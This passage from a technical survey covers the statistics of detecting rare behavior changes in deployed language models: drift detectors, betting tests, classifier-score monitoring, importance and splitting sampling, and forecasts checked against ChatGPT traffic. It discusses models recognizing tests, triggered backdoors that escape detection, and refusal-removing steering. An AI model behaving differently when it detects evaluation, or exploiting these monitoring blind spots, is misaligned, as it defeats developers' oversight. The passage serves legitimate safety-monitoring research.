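Several of these problems become easier if the developer chooses the inputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a model by repeatedly sending it the single letter "x". Each request asks for one token of output (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages over several requests. In experiments on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although it had more difficulty with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

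Hourly tests would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices and would not be affected by the amount or mix of user traffic. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each one model served by one company, for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. These remain unconfirmed because none of the companies they contacted explained what had happened.

The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a change in the response to "x" doesn't show whether a rare behavior has become more frequent. It also tests only the shared model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the changes that such monitoring covers, including fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts, but the list doesn't include changes to an agent's private memory.

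The developer can test the behavior directly by constructing situations in which it might occur. Writing the 77 suitable cases might take a few days, whereas it takes 7.7 million interactions for that many to appear naturally. The cases have to be independent, because 77 versions of one scenario would provide much less evidence. The test measures the share of these situations in which the behavior occurs, so the developer still needs the logs to show how often such situations arise before calculating a rate per interaction.

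Kaur calculates how much evidence a well-chosen test can provide. In one example, a procedure elicits the harmful response in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and 10% of attempts on a safe one. A single attempt that doesn't elicit the harmful response then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With passive prompts, where the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 for the unsafe model and half that for the safe one, the same evidence takes about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response. If the procedure works equally well on both models, an unsuccessful attempt provides no evidence, so the developer has to know how it performs on each.

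The model may also recognize the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. In every category of conventional test, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, tests might miss a change in its deployed behavior. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behavior alone can't rule out such a model, because it may act exactly like a safe one in every test it recognizes. Tests built from real conversations reduce this risk. Williams and colleagues found signs of test recognition in replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

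Developers have to start keeping better records before the change occurs. A developer that starts recording segments, user codes and available tools today can't add them to conversations it has already deleted. Constructed tests cover only situations that someone thought of or found by searching. Neither better records nor constructed tests can reveal what a model would do under a trigger that no log contains and no tester has tried, or detect conduct that looks the same in the transcript whatever its cause.

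## Experiments with drift detectors

Companies that run spam filters and fraud detectors also have to watch for concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that makes the model less accurate. Several standard methods raise an alarm when this happens, but they were designed for events much more common than a one-in-a-million behavior. The running example, a doubling from 1 to 2 per million, can be used to compare how much data each method would need.

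### Error-rate monitors

João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It needs the correct answer for each prediction. After i predictions, it calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift when p + s exceeds p_min + 3·s_min. The operator then retrains the model on recent data.

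A developer could apply DDM to deployment logs by treating each instance of the behavior as an error. Before the first instance, p and s are both zero, so the alarm threshold is zero and the first instance sets off the alarm. DDM then starts again with an empty record, and the next instance sets it off again. The middle service would get about one alarm a day at the baseline rate and about two a day after the rate doubled.

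A long warm-up period fixes this, but old data still dilute any change because p is an average over all the logs since the start. If the rate doubles after 100 million interactions at baseline, p + s takes about 25 million more to cross the threshold, assuming average counts. After a billion interactions at baseline, it takes about 68 million. The CUSUM described earlier detects the same doubling in 12.3 million interactions, however long the rate was at baseline.

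### Adaptive windows

ADWIN (for "adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent observations. It divides the window at many points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the averages differ by more than a threshold at any point, it drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

The original threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent observations between 0 and 1. The probability that the average of n observations differs from its true mean by ε or more is at most

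2 · e^(−2nε²).

To keep this probability at 5% for a difference of one per million, n has to be ln(40)/(2ε²), or about 1.8 trillion interactions. The large service would take about 50 years to log that many, and the middle service about 5,000.

The figure is so high because Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the variance and has to hold even in the worst case. For a yes-or-no label, the variance is highest when both answers are equally likely, at 0.25. The variance of a one-in-a-million label is about one millionth, which is 250,000 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality includes the variance, σ²:

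2 · e^(−nε² / (2σ² + 2ε/3)).

When σ² is one millionth, n falls to about 9.8 million. This is close to the 9 million needed to detect a doubling with the exact Poisson test, although the two calculations use slightly different requirements.

ADWIN needs more interactions than either formula suggests because it compares two averages and allows for many dividing points. With the Hoeffding threshold and a 5% false-alarm setting, each half of the window would have to contain about 36 trillion interactions. Bifet and Gavaldà recognized that this threshold is too cautious when the variance is small and gave a variance-based version for practical use. After a billion interactions at the baseline rate, that version would need about 90 million more at double the rate for the average difference to cross the threshold. This is about seven times the CUSUM's delay, though the two false-alarm settings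 aren't directly comparable.

DDM and ADWIN are still available in River, an open-source Python library for learning from data streams. A developer that uses a drift detector to monitor rare behaviors should check which bound the detector relies on.

### Two-sample tests

Many systems get no feedback on whether a prediction was right, or get it much later. A two-sample test doesn't need this feedback, because it compares the whole distribution of a feature in a reference window with its distribution in recent data. The feature may be a classifier's score or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model.

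The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice for scores. For every possible score, it compares the share of observations at or below that score in each window, and its statistic is the largest difference. For embeddings, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether texts from the same window are more similar to each other than to texts from the other window.

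If a behavior's rate rises from 1 to 2 per million and nothing else changes, only a millionth of the distribution shifts. By the total variation limit, the KS difference can't exceed one millionth, even if the classifier gives every instance of the behavior a score that no harmless interaction receives. With n interactions in each window, the 5% threshold of the KS test is about 1.36 · √(2/n), which falls to one millionth only when n reaches about 3.7 trillion. A test on the counts of instances needs about 18 million interactions in each window.

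The KS test is so much worse because it uses one threshold for the whole distribution. A high threshold makes sense near the middle, where the shares vary a lot by chance, but it is too high for the extreme tail, where the rare instances are and the shares vary far less. The MMD has a similar weakness. With the usual settings, the squared MMD would rise by at most about two trillionths, and its chance variation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so it would also need on the order of a trillion interactions to detect the shift. Ordinary changes in what users ask about would set off both tests long before that.

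### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to an original model and a possibly changed one. A scoring function rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, then bets on how the next pair of scores will differ. If b is the original model's score, b′ the new model's score and φ the network's output, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

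(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The wealth is an e-process that starts at 1, and the test declares a change when the wealth reaches 20. The test checks only for changes larger than a tolerance ε, which the auditor can set above zero to ignore small differences. The size of a change is the largest difference in average output that a network of this type could produce between the two sets of scores.

For the toxicity test, the researchers fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They compared each version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts per comparison. Even for the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below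 5%.

The team also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and checked whether its toxicity had changed. Toxicity rose in all five cases, and it rose most after training on a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. That version was more toxic than one that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. When the tolerance was set low, the test detected all five changes in every run of 4,000 prompts.

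In the translation test, the scoring function was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at the change in Llama 3's scores when they added examples to its prompt, which raised its average from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. This difference was much larger than the tolerance, and the test detected it in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

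For the models trained on unsafe answers, the tolerance was zero. The smallest tolerance in the other tests was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. A rise of one instance per million responses would produce a distance of less than 0.000001, so that tolerance was at least 3,800 times too large to reveal it. Even with a tolerance of zero, the tests used far too few prompts to detect such a rise. If the original model shows a behavior once per million responses and the new model twice, the chance that either shows it in 4,000 prompts is only about 1%.

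The betting would work at these rates if the network started with the best bet. If the behavior's rate doubles and ε is zero, that bet multiplies the wealth by 4/3 when only the new model shows the behavior and by 2/3 when only the original does. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by 0.17 per million prompts on average and reaches ln 20 after about 18 million prompts, about as many as the earlier test with two equal windows needs. But the network has to learn this bet from examples, and there would be almost none. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

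### Detecting failures without labels

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to detect only the data changes that make a classifier less accurate. Their method, D3M, uses disagreement between models in place of the missing correct answers. If several models fit the training data about equally well but disagree on a new input, at least one of them must be wrong.

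D3M has three steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each input.
2. On many small batches of held-out data like the training data, D3M draws alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions.
3. After deployment, it calculates the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is higher than in, say, 90% of the earlier batches.

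The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which the new data were known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the average detection rate over ten runs, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
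| Tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the test data, accuracy dropped, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best competing methods.

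In the three benchmark tests, the change affected every new input, because all of them came from a different source. In a batch of 50, the disagreement rate can only move in steps of 2 percentage points, 20,000 times as large as a change of one per million.

Larger batches don't always help, as one of the study's theorems shows for an idealized version of D3M with two classes and a fixed correct answer for each input. D3M uses only the highest disagreement rate among the alternative models. Suppose one alternative disagrees with the deployed classifier on 2% of old inputs and 6% of new ones, while another goes from 8% to 5%. The first alternative's disagreement has tripled, which is a harmful shift under the study's definition. But the highest rate has fallen from 8% to 6%, so there is no reason for D3M to raise an alarm. In cases like this, the theorem limits D3M's power to a multiple of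 the permitted false alarm rate, whatever the sample size.

A more accurate classifier makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives can match its accuracy while often disagreeing with it. But for a rare change, the study's guarantee of high power requires extreme accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the largest increase in disagreement is more than twice the classifier's error rate. If only one input per million changes, that increase is at most one per million, so the error rate would have to be below one in 2 million. Even then, the sufficient sample size would be in the trillions or higher, because it grows with the inverse square of the increase.

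Nguyen and colleagues tested image and medical classifiers, not language models. In principle, a developer could use the same approach to check whether new traffic has made a grader's labels less reliable. It could detect a large loss of accuracy, but not a rise in the false positive rate from 100 to 101 per million, which looks the same as a doubling of the behavior.

### Shifts in safety classifier scores

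Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the KS test to monitor the scores of four classifiers that judge whether a prompt is harmful. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, most of them harmful. The five kinds included paraphrased harmful requests, text in Singlish and public jailbreak prompts. Leong tested each classifier on each kind with 20 random orderings and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

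The monitor detected the change in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), after an average of 42.7 prompts. With the smaller window, the average was 39.7. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. All 800 changed streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. Detection speed depended on the classifier and the kind of prompt. The monitor took an average of 23.5 prompts to detect jailbreaks with a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier and 93.9 to detect Singlish with Llama Guard 3.

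These delays are short because every prompt after the change came from the new group. A separate simulation mixed smaller shares of unusual scores into the stream, from 30% down to 4%. The KS test needed a share of at least 20% to detect the change in 80% of runs. A CUSUM on the scores could detect a 4% share after an average of 931 prompts. At 12%, the CUSUM detected every change after 88 prompts on average, while the KS test detected only 55% and took 1,421 prompts.

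The lowest share, 4%, is 40,000 per million. The simulation also made detection easier than it would be in practice by generating the scores from a simplified distribution and starting every detector at the moment of the change.

Even a CUSUM would need far more data if it monitored average scores instead of counting rare instances. One extra instance per million interactions raises the average score by at most one millionth, but the DeBERTa classifier's scores for harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 0.087. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 47 billion interactions by the earlier method for a known baseline, or about 15 months of logs from the large service. Converting each score into a yes-or-no label removes most of this variation if the threshold is high enough to exclude nearly all harmless prompts.

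Leong also tested the detectors on more varied harmless prompts, which matters for monitoring real traffic. When the prompts came from five sources instead of one, including code and creative writing, the KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. For the CUSUM, one run of this experiment produced false alarms in every stream, while another showed almost no increase in false alarms. Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

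The size of the reference window also affected detection. When the share of unusual prompts rose gradually to 30%, a KS test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. An earlier version of the study reported that a betting test was better at detecting weak changes, but Leong withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from the betting test's larger reference window.

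None of these three experiments planted a behavior at a rate close to one per million. A developer could do so with its own logs at moderate cost. It would grade 9 million interactions once, then simulate a doubling by inserting an average of nine extra transcripts that show the behavior, and check whether the alarm goes off. The rest of the log would keep its labels, so 100 repetitions would add only about 900 gradings. They would measure a detection rate near 80% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. But the repetitions would share the same natural instances, so they would understate the effect of chance. The grader may also recognize planted transcripts more easily than natural ones, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

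## Experiments that estimate rare rates by targeted sampling

The detectors tested so far rely on instances of the behavior appearing in a stream of data. A developer that can run the model can instead generate responses in a way that makes the rare behavior common, then correct the estimated rate for this oversampling.

With plain sampling, the relative standard error of an estimated rate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of responses and p is the true rate. To reduce this error to 10%, the developer needs an expected count of 100 instances of the behavior, which takes 100 million responses if the behavior occurs once per million. At 500 tokens per response, that is 50 billion tokens for every version of the model.

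### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Anthropic's forecasting method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to that query shows a given behavior. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The behavior's rate per interaction is the average elicitation probability across all the queries users send.

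The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment. It relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of a large sample tends toward one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Anthropic assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is now the elicitation probability. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the probability that a score exceeds x is 1 − e^(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). When x is large, this is almost exactly e^(−(x−μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

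ln(1/n) = a·ψₙ + b.

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to larger n. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

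| One query in | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Test set |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test set |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Averaging over the whole line gives a rate of about 1.3 per million interactions. More than 90% of that rate comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, and the test set contains only about one of those, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the line staying straight. Anthropic expects this by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls as training increases. Many of the curves it measured were roughly straight, but not all.

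### How accurate the forecasts were

For its main test, Anthropic generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It measured the probability that a model would answer each query with one fixed harmful sentence. Measuring this takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled responses. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The researchers used as few as 100 queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

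The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

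Other quantities were easier to predict. One was the share of queries whose probability of producing a key harmful word exceeded a threshold, such as 50%. Individual forecasts of this share were off by a factor of about six, and averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced this to about 2.4. Anthropic also sampled 100 to 500 full responses to each of 10,000 queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that experiment, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only 1.5, though the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for error. On multiple-choice questions testing for power-seeking and similar behavior, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

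These errors are large compared with a doubling. Even a small difference between test sets can more than double the estimate. If the one-in-1,000 query in the example had a probability of 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the two points would put the one-in-100,000 query at 3.9% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Running two model versions on the same queries might cancel much of the error, but the experiments did not test this.

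The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate that assumption. Anthropic tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, because checking larger ones would have taken millions to billions of queries. It expects the method to extend further and suggests using it for live monitoring, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far. A developer could then see that probability rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 before anyone receives a harmful response.

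### Importance sampling

Most elicitation probabilities are too low to measure by plain sampling, so the next set of methods tries to make them cheaper to estimate. In importance sampling, a second model that shows the behavior more often, called the proposal, writes the responses. Each response x then gets the weight

p(x) / q(x),

its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the behavior, divided by the number of responses drawn.

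Suppose 10% of the proposal's responses show the behavior, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely than the proposal to write each of those. Among 1,000 responses from the proposal, about 100 show the behavior, and each gets a weight of 0.00001. The estimated rate is one per million, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling needs about 100 million responses to reach the same precision.

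Real weights vary far more, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. A few responses with very large weights can dominate the estimate, and a run that misses them gives an estimate much too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created their proposal distributions by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. For harmful requests, they partly removed the direction in those activations associated with refusing. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they either mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's or switched to the original model after a set number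 of tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and applied them to all queries.

They tested five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely response, but it complied with 74% at least once in 10,000 random responses to each. Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also needed fewer responses to estimate how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts.

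The comparison provides little evidence about rates near one in a million. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 plain responses per request. A sample of that size would usually contain no instance of such a rare behavior, and they excluded requests for which it contained none. Even with 10 instances in 10,000 responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to confirm with samples of this size.

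Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted methods from statistical physics that don't need a second model. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Their sampler repeatedly cuts the current story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a preference for extreme readability scores. They ran the sampler with several strengths of this preference and combined the weighted samples to estimate the rate for the original model.

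### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting methods also concentrate effort on promising cases, but in stages. Suppose a behavior with a probability of one in a million requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The sampler estimates each chance from 1,000 cases, then continues from copies of the cases that succeeded. In the ideal case, multiplying the six estimates gives the overall probability with a relative standard error of about 23% from 6,000 cases, while plain sampling would need about 19 million for the same precision.

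For language models, the steps can be stages in writing a response. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses at once and pause them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they group the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the behavior, using the model's activations early on and a grader's score later. They then copy responses in the sparse groups and drop some in the crowded ones.

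For example, if 10 of 1,000 partial responses look likely to end in the behavior, together they carry 1% of the total weight. Copying them until there are 500 gives each a weight of 0.002%. If five of those end in the behavior, the estimate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Each group keeps its total weight, so a grouping that predicts the outcome poorly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

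Liu and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M. For one story opening, plain sampling of about a million responses produced toxic stories at a rate of 12.4 per million. Plain sampling needed 2.2 times as many responses as the best grouping to reach the same precision. Grouping by the grader's score alone needed more than twice as many responses as plain sampling, and random grouping needed more than five times as many.

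Each run used 14,336 responses. With the best grouping, estimates from different runs had a standard deviation of 20 per million, more than the rate itself. Plain sampling with the same number of responses would have given 29 per million. The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues gave 37, so it was less precise than plain sampling in this test. The reference rate is also uncertain, with a relative standard error of 28%, because it comes from 13 instances. The reported errors in the averages of the best versions, 1% to 4%, are therefore this small mostly by luck.

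### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Another method mixes the original model with a version that had less safety training. At every token, the developer combines the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine each token's probability. The developer then measures how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request, using several mixtures where compliance is common. In experiments, the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased, so the developer can extend the line to the original model alone to estimate its compliance rate.

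Suppose the rate is 10% when the original model's share is 40%, 1% at 52% and 0.1% at 64%. The rate falls tenfold with every 12 percentage points, so the forecast at 100% is one in a million. If the true line on a log scale passed through the same middle point but were 10% steeper, the rate at 100% would be 0.4 per million, so a small error in the slope could hide a doubling of the rate.

The method reportedly needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling for Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with refusals removed, but the task was to sort prompts, which is easier than measuring a rate. None of the prompts had produced a harmful response in 100 attempts, and the method had to separate those that produced at least one in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. If the original model's rare failures differ in kind from the less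 safe version's common ones, the line describes the wrong failures and may put the rate too low.

### Comparing two versions of a model

To detect a doubling from one per million, a developer would need about 18 million ordinarily sampled responses from each version, the same number as when comparing two windows of logs. If targeted sampling were twenty times as efficient, the developer would need only 900,000 from each, and could run both versions on the same prompts before releasing the new one.

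The result holds only for the prompts used. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, usually without changing the meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. A few prompts therefore can't represent the ways users phrase a request. Recorded conversations, which developers can replay, are a better source of prompts.

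How much targeted sampling helps depends on how the risk is spread over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 has a 1% chance of eliciting the behavior, the overall rate is one per million. Detecting a rise to two such prompts in 10,000 takes about 90,000 prompts when the baseline is known. With ordinary sampling, the developer needs 300 responses to a susceptible prompt for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior, or 27 million responses across all the prompts. That is three times the total needed to detect the same rise with one response per prompt. Targeted sampling that needed one-twentieth as many responses per prompt would reduce the 27 million to 1.35 million. But if one prompt in a million elicits the behavior every time, better sampling of responses doesn't help, because the developer still has to find the prompt.

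As with grader errors, any bias in the method has to be the same for both versions, but a steering direction or a mixing path may suit one version better than the other. Liu and colleagues compared two methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 responses per run, averaged over five runs:

| Type of harmful request | 10,000 plain responses | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
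| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Both methods are unbiased in theory, but at this sample size the importance sampling estimates were 31% and 44% too low in two categories and too high by more than a factor of two in the third. Errors of this size could make a rate appear to double between two model versions when it had not, or hide a real doubling.

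Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that estimators also differ in the errors they tend to make. They studied models with one to four layers, for which they knew the probability that a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. These probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and returned zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations tended to overestimate the probability. Their own splitting method was less biased, but it samples from an approximation of the model's activations, so its estimates can be wrong if the approximation is inaccurate. A developer that accepts false alarms to avoid missing a danger may prefer the method that overestimates, but for measuring a change in the rate, it matters more that the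 bias is stable than that it is cautious.

A developer can check for unequal bias by running both versions on prompts where the behavior is common enough to count directly, then comparing the direct counts with the targeted estimates. If the behavior appears once per 1,000 responses, counting it in 100,000 responses sampled without targeting gives a relative standard error of about 10%. Agreement at that rate makes the method more credible at one per million, but doesn't prove that it works there.

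Importance sampling also leaves grader errors in place, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's responses, and each false flag counts with its full importance weight. Since the method needs only hundreds or thousands of responses, people can read every flagged one, but they can't check the kinds of harmless responses that the proposal rarely produces. Importance sampling with steering also requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers seldom have for commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that don't write out reasoning first. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning and to longer conversations, where the developer would also have to simulate the user's replies.

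### Behaviors nobody has defined

All these methods require a definition of the behavior before sampling starts, because the definition determines which queries, partial responses or steered models count as promising. If a new version behaves in a way nobody anticipated, precise estimates for 20 known behaviors won't reveal it. Similarly, more logs don't help detect a behavior if its trigger never occurs in them.

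Liu and colleagues' method partly solves the problem of definitions that turn out to be too narrow. It draws every token from the original model, so the developer can regrade the saved responses under a new definition and still get an unbiased estimate. In one test, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. Estimates from the reused weighted ensemble samples differed from the new rate by 1% to 14%, while those from two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low because the proposals had rarely generated the milder kinds of toxic story. If the new behavior is unrelated to the original one, the saved responses contain few instances of it, and the estimate is unbiased but very noisy.

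Dorman and colleagues also searched for stories to which the model assigns an unusually low or high probability. This measure doesn't depend on any particular harm, so it can catch behaviors that a narrower target would miss. A developer could also exaggerate the difference between the old and new versions' logits and read the resulting text. This can reveal changes that nobody had listed, but the developer would still have to define each one before estimating how often it occurs in the deployed model.

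## Measured rates in ChatGPT traffic

Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations at random, without steering the model toward any behavior, so their results show how well ordinary sampling works on real traffic. They used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the three models after GPT-5, they forecast how often each of 20 behaviors would occur and compared the forecasts with production logs.

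The rates cover only the consumer chats that remained after the exclusions described earlier. Each is the share of responses that a grader flagged, uncorrected for the grader's errors. For GPT-5.4, the lowest rate was 2.2 per 100,000 responses, for reasoning in which the model states that it is in a test, and the highest was 322 per 100,000, for fabricated facts. Of the rates reported for the four models, only the one for extremist content from GPT-5 was as low as 0.1 per 100,000, or one per million.

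### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast a new model's rates, the researchers randomly sample user messages from the previous model's traffic and replay the conversations from those points with the new model. An automated audit searches the new model's responses for kinds of misbehavior not yet on their list. The researchers then finalize each grader's instructions and use the share of responses that grader flags as the forecast. After release, the same graders label responses from the new model's own traffic.

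Each replay produces a single response, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that every behavior stays as frequent as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety document published with that model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a line for each behavior, relating test results to production rates, but each line had only three points, one for each earlier model.

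The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the registered analysis. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The replay had forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 322. The forecast was closer to the measured rate than GPT-5.2's mistaken rate was, but not as close as GPT-5.2's correct rate.

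The table gives the probability of a result at least this favorable to the replay if it were no better than the other method.

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 64% | 13% |
| April 20, after improvements to the replay | 20% | 0.6% |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 66% | 4.7% |

The final analysis doesn't show that the replay beats the previous rate overall. It narrowly favors the replay over Challenging Prompts, but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

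These tests also give rare behaviors very little weight. If the forecast is p and the graders flag K of N responses, the score is

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The forecast for extremism was off by a larger factor than the one for fabricated facts, but fabricated facts had 73 times as much effect on the comparison with the previous rate. A method could do well on this score and still be badly wrong about the rarest behaviors.

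### The rarest new behavior the audit could find

Williams and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 showed any new kind of misaligned behavior. They assumed the audit would find every new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each kind.

The detection threshold follows from the Poisson distribution. The expected count μ has to be large enough that fewer than ten instances would appear at most 0.5% of the time:

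e^(−μ) · (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ⁹/9!) ≤ 0.005.

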